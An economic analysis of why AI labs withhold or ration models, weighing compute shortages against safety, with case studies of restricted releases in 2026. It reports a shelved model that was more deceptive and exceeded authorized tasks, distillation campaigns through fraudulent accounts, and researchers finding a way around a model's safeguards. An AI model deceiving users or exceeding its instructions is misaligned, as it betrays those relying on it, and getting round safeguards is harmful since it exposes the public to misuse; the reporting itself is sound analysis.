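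Evidence of strategic withholding would therefore have to come from how a lab uses its chips. The clearest sign would be more idle chips than breakdowns and sensible reserves can explain, at times when customers would pay well above the cost of running them.

Outsiders can't yet run this test on a lab. Joskow and Kahn could run it on power companies because the companies' hourly output was public, mostly through an environmental agency's records. The GPU-hour logs that Dean and Larsen propose for slowing AI research would provide similar data. Investigators could then repeat the Duke comparison by checking whether labs that had sold most of their capacity at fixed prices left fewer chips idle than labs that sold at current prices.

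The owners of the unused servers reported in late 2026 were trying to rent them out, so they don't seem to have been withholding them. A lab that rented chips it didn't need and refused to sublet them during a shortage would be more suspicious.

### Selling a weaker version beside a stronger one

A lab can also give the public a deliberately weakened model and keep the full one for customers who pay more. Deneckere and McAfee (1996), in *Damaged Goods*, showed that manufacturers sometimes damage part of their own output so they can charge different customers different prices. In 1990, for example, IBM introduced a cheaper laser printer that was 50 percent slower than the expensive one. According to the University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017), the two were identical except for a few extra chips that slowed the cheaper one down. Tesla similarly used software to limit the battery in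 one of its cars to 60 kilowatt-hours, although it could hold 75. Tesla removed the limit when owners in Florida had to flee a disaster.

Suppose 10 companies and 20 individuals each have a task that takes a lab's new model one GPU-hour. Each company would pay $20 to use the full model or $8 to use a weakened copy. Each individual would pay $6 for the full model or $5 for the weakened copy.

If the lab sells only the full model, it earns the most by charging $20 and selling only to the companies, which brings in $200. If it also sells the weakened copy for $5, the individuals buy it. Each company would gain $3 by buying the weakened copy instead, so the lab has to cut the full model's price to $17 to keep them, and it takes in $270. Nobody is worse off, because the companies save $3 each and the individuals get a model they would otherwise have gone without. Deneckere and McAfee note that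 deliberately weakening a product can have this result. But if the lab would otherwise have sold the full model to everyone at a low price, the companies lose.

McAfee (2007), in *Pricing Damaged Goods*, proves that selling a weakened version alongside the full one doesn't raise profit if the weakened version is worth the same fraction of the full one to every buyer. In the example, the copy is worth five-sixths of the full model to individuals. If it were worth five-sixths to the companies as well, the lab could charge them only $8.33 for the full model and would take in about $183 in total, less than it earns from the companies alone.

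Scarcity changes the result because a weakened copy takes as much chip time as the original. The next table subtracts a running cost of $0.50 an hour for a lab with spare chips, or the $4 that each hour could earn elsewhere for a lab whose chips are all in use.

| What the lab sells | Spare chips | Full fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Full model only | $195 | $160 |
| Full model and a weakened copy | $255 | $150 |
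| Full model and a smaller model that needs half the chip time | $260 | $190 |

A lab with spare chips gains $60 by selling the weakened copy, while a lab whose chips are all in use loses $10 by doing so. A shortage therefore discourages labs from weakening a large model but encourages them to offer the public a smaller one that uses less compute. Slower service also differs from IBM's slow printer, because it can save chip time by letting the lab answer more users in each batch.

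### Protecting a model from copying

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of large-scale distillation from its Claude models. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000.

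Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the labs went through resellers that spread requests across many accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with ordinary traffic. A typical request looked harmless until thousands of variations of it arrived, all aimed at the same ability. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

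These accusations come from a competitor. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through network addresses and other technical records, and that in some cases other companies saw the same activity. It also calls distillation a legitimate method that labs routinely use on their own models. Fortune (2026) asks where the line is between theft and standard practice.

Copying a model takes little chip time. At Epoch AI's rates for Kimi K2.6, generating 16 million answers would take 800 GPU-hours if the requests were short and 32,000 if they were very long. In either case, a lab with 100,000 of these GPUs could finish in less than 20 minutes. Claude may need several times as much, but that would still be a tiny part of Anthropic's capacity. Limits designed to save chips therefore do little to stop copying. A lab that wants to prevent it has to look at who its customers are and what they ask.

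Keeping a model from the public would be a more drastic defence against copying, and it makes sense if the sales are worth less than the damage from copying. In the earlier examples, selling the premium model was worth $165 to a lab with spare chips and $60 to a lab with none to spare. If copying would cost either lab $70 in future profits, the lab with spare chips still gains $95 by releasing the model, but the other lab loses $10.

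The damage from copying may also be smaller during a shortage. A lab that already turns customers away loses few sales when some of them switch to a copy, at least until it has enough chips to serve everyone. If the shortage reduced the damage from $70 to $50, the lab with a full fleet would release the model after all.

Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery that labs short of chips have an additional reason to prevent others from copying their models. A good copy gives customers a cheaper alternative, which lowers the price a lab can charge. It also gives other companies something profitable to run, so they will bid more for chips that the lab wants. Suppose a cloud company could earn $5 per GPU-hour with a copied model and only $4 with the best alternative. To rent those chips, a lab would have to offer more than $5 instead of more than $4. On 100,000 chips, the extra dollar per hour would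 cost the lab nearly $900 million a year.

The effect on prices is easier to believe than the effect on chips. If a lab keeps its model from being copied, every other chip buyer, including its closest rivals, shares the benefit of lower rents. The copiers can also turn to another lab's model. One lab would therefore get only a small part of the benefit, although all the leading labs together might get a lot. Thompson offers this as an argument about incentives and doesn't estimate the size of the effect.

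Anthropic's published response to copying was less drastic than withholding its models. It built systems to detect suspicious patterns, tightened checks on the types of account that copiers abused most, and shared information with other labs. It was also working on ways to make its models' answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. A lab with good defences like these has less reason to withhold a model from everyone.

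### Models that may be too valuable to sell

A lab can use its best model to build products instead of selling access to it. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that the choice depends on how far ahead the lab is. A lab with a long lead should sell access at a high markup, because nobody else can offer anything as good. If several labs are equally advanced, competition pushes down the price of access, and the profits go to whoever has the best products and enough chips to serve them.

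According to the article, OpenAI and Anthropic have a narrow lead. If a lab in this position sells access to its best model, other software companies can build products as good as its own, but if it keeps the model to itself, they have to use older technology. Labs increasingly compete with their own customers through products such as Claude Code and Codex.

*How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* makes a stronger version of the argument, using financial trading as an example. Knowing something that other traders don't is valuable, but the total value shrinks as more firms learn it. The essay assumes that the total is inversely proportional to the number of firms. An advantage worth $100 million to one firm would then be worth a total of $50 million to two firms, or $10 million to ten. A lab that sold the same model to all ten could charge them at most $10 million in total, but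 if it kept the model and did the trading itself, it could make $100 million.

But the lab could get much of that money without trading, by selling exclusive access to one firm. Most uses of AI also differ from trading. A hospital that uses a model to read scans loses nothing when another hospital does the same, so the lab can earn more by selling to both. And by the essay's estimate, trading firms together make about $200 billion a year from trading. A tenth of that would be $20 billion, well below Anthropic's annualized revenue of nearly $33 billion for the first half of 2026.

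The essay points to some early signs that labs are moving this way. It says that they keep new models internal for longer than safety tests require, and that Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio, which could help it discover drugs. Longer internal use is weak evidence, since labs also want their best models for research.

A compute shortage gives a lab more reason to keep a model for its own products. Suppose a GPU-hour earns $9 in the lab's own product and $6 when the lab sells access to other companies. A lab with spare chips nets $5.50 on each hour it sells, so it should refuse only customers whose competing products would cost it more than that. A lab whose chips are all in use loses $3 on every hour it diverts from its own product, even if the customer doesn't compete with it. Microsoft made a similar choice when it supplied its Copilot products before Azure. The incentive lasts only as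 long as the lab's own products have enough users to fill the chips.

The main argument against hoarding models is lost revenue. Big Technology's article acknowledges that keeping the best models off the market would probably destroy much of the labs' income from selling access, just as they prepare to go public. Competition makes selling access less profitable, but it also makes it easier for angry customers to switch labs, and the article counts five to seven that may be near the top. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has rejected hoarding, saying of the technology, "I want to put that in everyone's hands".

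A lab could reserve a new model for its own products for a few months while it sells access to the previous one, and lose only the customers who insist on the newest. This seems more likely than never selling access to the new model, especially when the lab doesn't have enough chips to launch it everywhere at once.

### When a lab also gives a safety reason

A lab often has both commercial and safety reasons for the same restriction. Anthropic's main argument against distillation is that copied models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using them for biological weapons or cyberattacks. That argument can be true even though Anthropic also makes more money when nobody copies Claude. Thompson lists several commercial reasons for Anthropic to restrict its Mythos model, but still supports using it to find and repair software flaws before attackers exploit them.

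Readers can't tell from a lab's announcement whether danger or commercial loss led it to withhold a model. For the lab with a full fleet, the premium model's sales are worth $60. Suppose the lab also expects the model to cause $100 of harm. If copying would cost the lab $40, it would release a harmless model, so the danger is decisive. If copying would cost it $70, it would withhold the model even if the model were harmless. The lab's staff might sincerely believe in the danger in both cases, and the lab could publish the same explanation.

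A commercial motive to withhold a model makes it cheaper for a lab to act on a real danger. It may also make the lab's managers too quick to accept weak evidence of danger, since they would profit from believing it. Both effects are plausible. The first gives outsiders a reason to trust the lab's explanation more, and the second gives them a reason to trust it less.

The motive alone doesn't prove that a lab is withholding a model, because labs always have that motive. Rivals can try to copy any model a lab sells, yet labs release most of their models, so something else must explain why they hold a particular one back. Even the California economists, who had hourly output data and the contrast with Duke, couldn't prove withholding for any single plant.

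The details of a restriction are better evidence of a lab's motive. A lab worried about hacking would give defenders access even if they could pay little, and would closely monitor its own use of the model. A lab worried about copying would exclude other AI developers, however good their security. A lab protecting its products would refuse access to companies with competing products, including those that pose no obvious security risk, such as a maker of accounting software.

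## Restricted and shelved models in 2026: danger or lack of compute

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of a lab withholding a finished model from the public. Anthropic said the model was too good at breaking into software to release. Others suspected the company also lacked the chips to serve it. Outsiders can partly check both explanations by looking at how much compute a release would need, whether the lab refuses people who would pay the posted price, what happens before access widens, and whether the lab keeps using the model itself.

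### What Anthropic did with Mythos Preview

Anthropic saw signs during training that the model would be unusually capable. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its technical report on the model, staff began using an early version widely on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. In tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and, without human help, worked out how to exploit them.

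On 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, Anthropic announced the model and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that instead gave access to 11 outside launch partners for defending software, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The terms allowed partners to use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, about five times the price of its Opus model.

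Anthropic gave specific evidence that Mythos Preview was dangerous. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine. Developers had fixed all of these flaws before Anthropic described them.

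Withholding Mythos gave defenders time to repair flaws before attackers could use the same model to find them. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in early May that the company had identified tens of thousands of vulnerabilities and that developers had fixed only a small fraction of them. He guessed that the other labs were one to three months behind and Chinese models perhaps six to 12. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already done almost as well as Mythos in a British government test of a complete cyberattack. The restriction would lose much of its value once rivals sold equally capable models, unless the rivals' safeguards kept attackers from using them.

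Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous models, did not require it to withhold the model, and the decision did not come from that policy, according to a footnote in the system card. Anthropic also judged that catastrophic risk from new chemical or biological weapons would remain low even if it released the model to everyone. The decision therefore rested on a separate judgement about hacking. A worried lab might well go beyond its rules, but without a published threshold for hacking, outsiders can't tell how much danger Anthropic thought justified withholding the model, or whether its chip supply affected the decision. The company attributes the decision "largely" to the model's hacking skills, which leaves room for other reasons.

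### How much compute Mythos needed

Ben Thompson made the main published case that Anthropic also withheld Mythos for lack of compute, arguing in Stratechery that the company was already short of compute for its existing models. As Bloomberg described it, OpenAI's note to investors, which people often cite alongside Thompson's article, did not claim that Anthropic had withheld Mythos for lack of chips. OpenAI was also promoting its own spending on data centres, which some critics considered too costly.

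Amodei replied that Mythos used a "very tiny fraction" of the company's compute. This is easy to believe. According to Forlini, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026. If the partners used all $100 million of their free usage in that quarter, and each dollar of usage cost Anthropic a dollar of compute, their usage would still have taken less than 2 percent of the total. If Anthropic needed only a dollar of compute for every $6.70 of usage, as it seems to for paying customers, the share would have been about 0.3 percent. These estimates exclude use by Anthropic's own staff.

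But a small restricted release doesn't show how much compute a public one would need. Suppose customers had switched from Opus to Mythos for work that took up a fifth of their chip time, and Mythos needed twice as much chip time per token. That ratio is a guess from a LessWrong post about Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos. Paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of the year, so the switch would have required up to 5 percent more compute overall. That is three to 20 times the partners' free usage, before counting any new demand.

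Amodei and Thompson could therefore both be right. The partners used few chips, but a public launch could still have made service worse for everyone else. In Chang's interview *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei said that Anthropic had planned for its compute to grow tenfold in a year, but that revenue had more than tripled in the first quarter. At that rate, revenue would grow about 80-fold in a year. He denied that the company had bought too little compute by any reasonable standard and said it could get large amounts over several months. Anthropic could thus easily have been short of chips in April.

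### Refusing buyers at the posted price

Thompson's argument is strongest for flat-fee subscriptions, where extra use brings in no extra revenue. But Anthropic could have left Mythos out of those plans and sold it by the token to anyone willing to pay $25 and $125.

Whether a lab short of chips would want those buyers depends on how much chip time the model needs. Suppose Opus earns $4 per GPU-hour, like the old model in the earlier examples. Mythos Preview, at five times the price per token, would then earn:

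| Chip time per token compared with Opus | Revenue per GPU-hour | Gain from moving an hour from Opus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | $10 | $6 |
| 5 times | $4 | $0 |
| 8 times | $2.50 | −$1.50 |

If Mythos Preview needed twice the chip time of Opus, Anthropic would have earned more from its scarce chips by selling the model to new buyers. The shortage would explain its refusal to sell to them only if the model needed more than five times as much chip time as Opus. That is possible, since Anthropic cut the price by 60 percent in June when it replaced Mythos Preview with Mythos 5, which it described as comparable or somewhat stronger, and part of the cut may reflect lower chip use. Even then, a lab worried only about chips could have charged more than $125 or served new buyers last.

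Amodei told Chang that withholding Mythos had hurt Anthropic commercially. This fits the first row of the table better than the last, but he had a reason to say it, because a restriction looks more sincere when it costs the company money. Fear of distillation could also explain the refusal, since a rival could pay the posted price and copy the model.

### The government's claim to priority

In late April, Anthropic wanted to add about 70 organisations to the roughly 50 that already had access to Mythos. The White House opposed the plan for two reasons, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, which draws on reports by Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal. Officials feared misuse and feared that Anthropic lacked the compute to serve about 120 organisations without making the model worse for the government. The National Security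 Agency was already using the model.

Officials had become interested in Mythos soon after its launch. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles met Amodei in mid-April, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted that agencies could use the model to strengthen their defences. Meanwhile, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the two failed to agree on military uses of Claude. Part of the government was therefore trying to protect its access to Anthropic while the Pentagon was trying to avoid the company.

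David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, and other officials believed that Anthropic had less compute than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Anthropic had signed new chip deals, but these would take time to add capacity. The company replied, "Compute is not a constraint," and said it was discussing additional partners with the government (Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*). That reply concerned the 70 organisations, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic could have served the public.

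The usage figures support Anthropic's position on the 70 additional organisations. The first 50 or so had an average of about $2 million of free usage each. If 70 more used the same amount, their usage would total $140 million, or at most 2.5 percent of one quarter's spending on compute. The officials' worry makes more sense if Anthropic ran Mythos on a small, fixed set of machines, because partners could then slow one another down even while the company had plenty of chips elsewhere.

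Even so, excluding organisations is a crude way to protect one customer's service. Under the priority plans that Chao and Wilson describe, the NSA would get guaranteed capacity and the other partners would share the rest. Anthropic could have served all 120 organisations this way, with the newcomers waiting at busy times. That would have addressed the concern about compute but not security, so the demand to exclude the newcomers suggests that security mattered more, or that the government wanted few others to have the model. The Next Web leans towards the second interpretation.

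The security worry had some basis. On the day Anthropic announced the restricted release, a small group in a private online forum gained unauthorised access to Mythos. Each new partner adds employees and accounts that an intruder could exploit. But keeping out an organisation that maintains important software leaves flaws in that software unfixed for longer, and the government didn't have to bear that harm to claim priority.

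### What changed before access widened

Five weeks later, on 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced an expansion to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, more than twice the number the White House had opposed. The company said it had worked with the government for several weeks, and each organisation had to meet its security requirements before getting access. The new group included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

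The screening suggests that security concerns had delayed the expansion. But Anthropic's capacity may have grown over the same weeks. In mid-May the company had raised its Claude Code limits by 50%, which it would have been unlikely to do without spare chips.

Anthropic said on 2 June that a public release would need robust safeguards that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the Mythos class, with safeguards that it called strong enough. The company is very unlikely to have developed them in a week, and most likely settled for less precision. On 2 June it had described the difficulty as making safeguards both strong and precise, and on 9 June it admitted that the new ones would block some harmless requests, which it had accepted in order to release the model quickly.

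Fable 5 runs with classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation. When a classifier flags a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. In Anthropic's early data, Opus 4.8 answered none of the requests in more than 95 percent of sessions. The company had offered outsiders rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, and none had found one in more than 1,000 hours of testing, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one.

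Anthropic offered Mythos 5, the model without the cyber safeguards, only to vetted organisations. It is the same underlying model as Fable 5, and both went on sale at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. An answer from either therefore takes about the same chip time, apart from the small amount used for screening. A shortage of chips can't explain why anyone could buy Fable 5 by the token on the first day while Anthropic refused to sell Mythos 5 to the same people at the same price.

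Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a price of $8 and $40, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost, but is still limited to vetted security teams and life scientists. The public can use the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. Anthropic has widened access to Mythos through application programmes, including one launched in October with three levels of access for security professionals. This is consistent with concern about who uses the dangerous abilities. Fear of copying by rivals is a poor explanation, because a rival could learn most of the model's other skills from Fable.

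### Where compute did limit Fable 5

Compute still affected the launch of Fable 5. When Anthropic limited the model to two weeks in subscription plans, it said it would restore access once it had enough capacity, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026). The limit did not apply to customers who paid by the token.

Safeguards limited what the public could do with the same model, and compute separately determined whether subscribers could use it under a flat fee. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview in April, it could also have reduced the strain on its chips by limiting flat-fee use. A shortage therefore seems to be a reason to ration Mythos rather than withhold it altogether.

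Anthropic never fully carried out its plan to remove Fable 5 from subscriptions. From 20 July it kept the model in its more expensive plans, where subscribers could use up to half their weekly allowance on it. Subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan had to pay separately to use it and received a one-time credit of $100. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes the change to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and wonders whether Anthropic will have to scale back its training. The Decoder (2026) reports that Sol performed about as well as Fable at a third of the cost, and that Anthropic called demand for Fable hard to manage and was investing in more capacity.

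So Anthropic widened subscribers' access while it was apparently still short of chips. A lab can always free up chips for a model by taking them from something else, and a strong rival gives it a reason to do so. Anthropic's help page, *Claude Fable models on your plan*, shows that the Pro plan still doesn't include the Fable models in its normal allowance. Pro subscribers, who pay the least per month, still have to pay by the token for these models, as one would expect if chips were scarce.

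### The export controls of June

On 12 June, three days after launching Fable 5, Anthropic received a US government order that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official who said the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone.

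*The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government acted after a phone call from Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive. Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that the demonstration it had seen exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them without any workaround. Anthropic argued that if regulators applied this standard to everyone, no leading lab could release a new model.

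A lack of chips plainly did not cause this shutdown, because Anthropic had been serving both models until that evening. The order in which they returned also suggests that security was the reason. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the version without cyber safeguards, for selected US organisations. Everyone else had to wait until 1 July. If the government had cared only about how dangerous each version was, Fable 5 should have come back first. Officials evidently gave more weight to who would use the model, and once again the government chose which users had priority.

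Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced the end of the controls on 30 June. The Commerce Department had dropped them after the company agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Before access returned, Anthropic also added safeguards against the method that Amazon's researchers had found. This is evidence about the government's motives, not Anthropic's, and it doesn't show that the danger was as great as officials believed. If Anthropic's account of the demonstration is right, the 19 days without the models prevented very little harm.

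### OpenAI's staged and shelved models

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages at the US government's request, so it is hard to tell what OpenAI would have done on its own. A staged launch gives officials time to test a model, but it also gives the lab time to add chips before the next group of customers arrives. A lab that already wanted to start slowly would lose nothing by agreeing. The low price of GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that any shortage was mild by July, since a lab short of chips for a popular model has little reason to charge a third of its rival's price. The low price could also mean that Sol needs fewer chips.

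GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble sticking to authorized tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead in November.

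Shelving an update saves little chip time if its users carry on with the previous version. If customers use 100 GPU-hours of GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.1 would have needed 10 percent more for the same work, shelving it would have saved ten GPU-hours. Limits on the heaviest subscribers could have saved more without holding back the model. The timing could suggest a shortage, since OpenAI's pause on new $200 subscriptions ended only on 29 September, a day after the report about GPT-6.1. But if GPT-6.1 had needed less chip time than its predecessor, a shortage would have been a reason to release it sooner.

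A lab waiting for chips would also probably release the same model once they arrived. OpenAI replaced GPT-6.1 Astra instead, which is consistent with a problem in the model itself. That problem didn't have to be a danger to the public. Businesses don't want an agent that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI might have shelved the model even if it cared only about sales.

### Where the two causes cannot be separated

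The cases give different answers:

| Decision | Did the lab refuse paying buyers? | What came before wider access? | Explanation that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding Mythos Preview from the public | Yes | Vetting, safeguards and probably more chips | Danger or copying, perhaps with a shortage |
| Limiting Mythos 5 and its successors to vetted users | Yes | Approval of each applicant | Danger |
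| Limiting Fable 5 in subscription plans | No, it sold the model by the token | A strong rival and perhaps more chips | Shortage |
| Releasing GPT-5.6 in stages | Unclear | Unclear | The government's request, with OpenAI's own motive unclear |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | It never went on sale | A successor took its place | Danger or poor quality |

A lab's internal use of a model does not always show whether it withheld the model because of danger or lack of compute. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the announcement, and the company kept the model for its own work while withholding it from the public. This is consistent with a fear of hackers, since the danger comes from outsiders using the model, and with a shortage of compute, since the lab may want the chips for research. Internal use would be stronger evidence in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, because the worry there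 was how the model itself behaved. If OpenAI had let that model run freely on its own systems after shelving it, the safety explanation would be harder to believe.

Mythos Preview is the hardest case because a shortage and a danger can jointly cause a lab to withhold a model. The lab in the earlier example expected $100 of harm from its premium model and withheld it only when chips were short, but it would have released a harmless model during the same shortage. Neither cause was enough on its own, so neither can be singled out as the real reason.

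A decision to withhold a model during a shortage therefore reveals less about how dangerous the lab thinks the model is. In the example, it shows only that the lab estimates the harm at more than $60, whereas with spare chips it would show an estimate above $165. If Anthropic was as short of compute in April as Thompson thought, its restriction of Mythos Preview is weaker evidence of serious concern than the same decision by a lab with spare compute.

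The later Mythos models come closer to showing what Anthropic would do with more chips. The chip market had eased by late November, but Anthropic still refused to sell Mythos 5.2 to unvetted buyers. It was selling them the same underlying model with safeguards, so concern about misuse, or about how the government would react to misuse, was evidently enough to keep the unguarded version restricted. In April, Anthropic had no guarded version to sell. Outsiders would need the company's internal forecasts from that spring of how much compute a public launch would take, and what it would displace, to know whether Anthropic would have released Mythos Preview with more chips.

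## How scarcity changes competition between labs

A lab that withholds its best model may lose customers to a rival that releases its own. The number it loses depends on both the rival's model and the rival's supply of chips, because serving each customer takes chip time.

### How many customers a rival can take

Suppose a lab has *N* customers who each need one GPU-hour, and a share *d* of them would rather switch to a rival than do without the new model. If the rival has *S* hours of spare capacity, then

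customers lost = min(*d* × *N*, *S*)

which is the number who want to leave or the number the rival can serve, whichever is smaller. With 30 customers and *d* = 0.5, 15 want to leave. All 15 can go if the rival has 20 spare hours, but only five can go if it has five, and nobody can if it has none.

In the earlier examples, withholding the premium model cost $165 when the lab had spare chips and $60 when its fleet was full, not counting customers lost to rivals. Suppose each lost customer would have brought in $10 of future profit.

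| Rival's spare hours | Customers lost | Cost of withholding, lab with spare chips | Cost of withholding, lab with a full fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | $315 | $210 |
| 5 | 5 | $215 | $110 |
| 0 | 0 | $165 | $60 |

An industry-wide shortage cuts the cost of withholding the model from $315 to $60. If only the withholding lab is short, the cost falls to $210 because its chips have other uses, but the lab still loses all 15 customers to the rival. A lab with a full fleet that expects the model to do $100 of harm would withhold it only if the rival had fewer than four spare hours.

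A compute shortage can drive away a lab's customers by making its service worse. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes frequent outages at Anthropic in the spring of 2026. The company's attempts to free up computing capacity accidentally made Claude Code worse at least three times, once for more than a month. Over the same period, many insiders moved back to OpenAI's tools for programming and research. OpenAI's models had also improved, so the shortage was probably only part of the reason. Second Thoughts cites an estimate that OpenAI had contracted for twice as much future data-centre capacity as Anthropic.

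A rival can take on more customers than its idle chips could serve, because it can also drop less valuable work. If its least valuable work earns $4 an hour and the new customers would pay $6, it gains by taking them even when every chip is busy. *S* should therefore include every hour of chip time that the rival values at less than the new customers would pay. The customers the rival drops will then look for another supplier, and the withholding lab can take them. Replacing $6 customers with $4 ones reduces the lab's revenue less than losing the $6 customers and not replacing them.

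A rival can also buy more chips, which lets it serve more customers but leaves another lab with less capacity. Thompson predicts in Stratechery that the lab with the most popular products will beat the lab with the most chips, because its revenue will pay for capacity that other companies already own. He cites Anthropic's deal for a large supply of TPUs, Google's own AI chips. TSMC can make only so many chips, so Anthropic in effect took these from Google.

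### Price competition when capacity is fixed

Limited capacity softens competition. If two firms sell the same product and either could serve the whole market, each gains by undercutting the other until the price falls to cost. Kreps and Scheinkman (1983) showed that this can change if the firms have to choose their capacity before they set prices. They then build too little capacity to meet demand at that price, so they can charge more, as in Antoine Augustin Cournot's nineteenth-century theory.

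Suppose customers would use ten GPU-hours if they were free, and one fewer for each dollar of price. Two labs can each buy chips for $1 per hour supplied. With unlimited supply, competition would push the price down to $1. If the labs have to buy the chips before they set prices, each buys enough for three hours and charges $4. A lab that cut its price to $3.90 would earn less, because it already sells all its hours at $4. If it bought enough chips for a fourth hour, the price would drop to $3 and its profit would fall from $9 to $8.

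A better model attracts customers much as a lower price does. A lab that has sold all its computing capacity can use a new model to attract customers who pay more, but it can't serve more customers overall unless the model needs less chip time. Its rivals therefore have less to fear from the release and less reason to rush out their own models.

The result depends on who gets the cheaper hours, though. The economist De Francesco explains that it holds under the "efficient" rationing rule, by which the customers who value the service most buy from the cheaper firm. Suppose one lab in the example raises its price to $5 while the other stays at $4. Under the efficient rule, the first lab sells two hours and takes in $10, less than the $12 it earned before. But if the cheaper lab serves customers at random, it leaves more of the customers willing to pay $5. The first lab can then sell 2.5 hours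 and take in $12.50, so the price of $4 is no longer stable.

*Long-Run Competition in Capacity, Short-Run Competition in Price, and the Cournot Model* (Davidson and Deneckere, 1986) concludes that Cournot's outcome is unlikely in markets where scarce capacity doesn't always go to the customers who would pay most. Competition in these markets tends to be fiercer than Cournot's theory predicts, and firms tend to end up with different sizes and prices. This applies to AI labs because they ration partly by usage limits and closed sign-ups, so a $20 subscriber with a trivial request may get chip time that someone else would have paid much more for. Scarcity probably softens competition between labs, but by less than Kreps and Scheinkman's result suggests.

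### The advantage of releasing first

Release dates matter most when the first lab to launch gains a lasting advantage. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each deploy a possibly unsafe technology now or test it privately and decide later. A firm that deploys alone gets a larger share of the market, but it may cause a catastrophe and would pay for only part of the harm. If the technology proves unsafe, the firm can withdraw it.

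When the technology is fairly likely to be safe, competition may lead both firms to release too early because neither wants to be second. When the risk is higher, each may wait for the other to go first and reveal whether the technology is safe, even if they would earn more together by both releasing. When the risk is high enough, both wait, as they would if they were cooperating. Premature release is more common when the two technologies are similar, because both are then more likely to turn out safe, so a firm loses more by being second.

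Choi and colleagues name three sources of a first-mover advantage: data from users, the difficulty customers have in switching products, and the use of a strong model to build the next one. A chip shortage weakens the first two, since a lab can't collect data from customers it turns away or make them dependent on its product. If a launch would normally win 15 customers but the lab has chips for only five, it gains a third as much by going first. The third advantage doesn't require a release, so a lab short of chips can still gain a lead by finishing a strong model early and using it internally. Labs can therefore keep racing to develop models even if they race less to release them.

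### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of succeeding and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

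Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* = 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that gives up a little safety raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and each extra chance is worth the safety level times *e*. The cost is a greater risk of disaster in the one case in *n* where it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when

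safety = μ ÷ (*e* × *n*)

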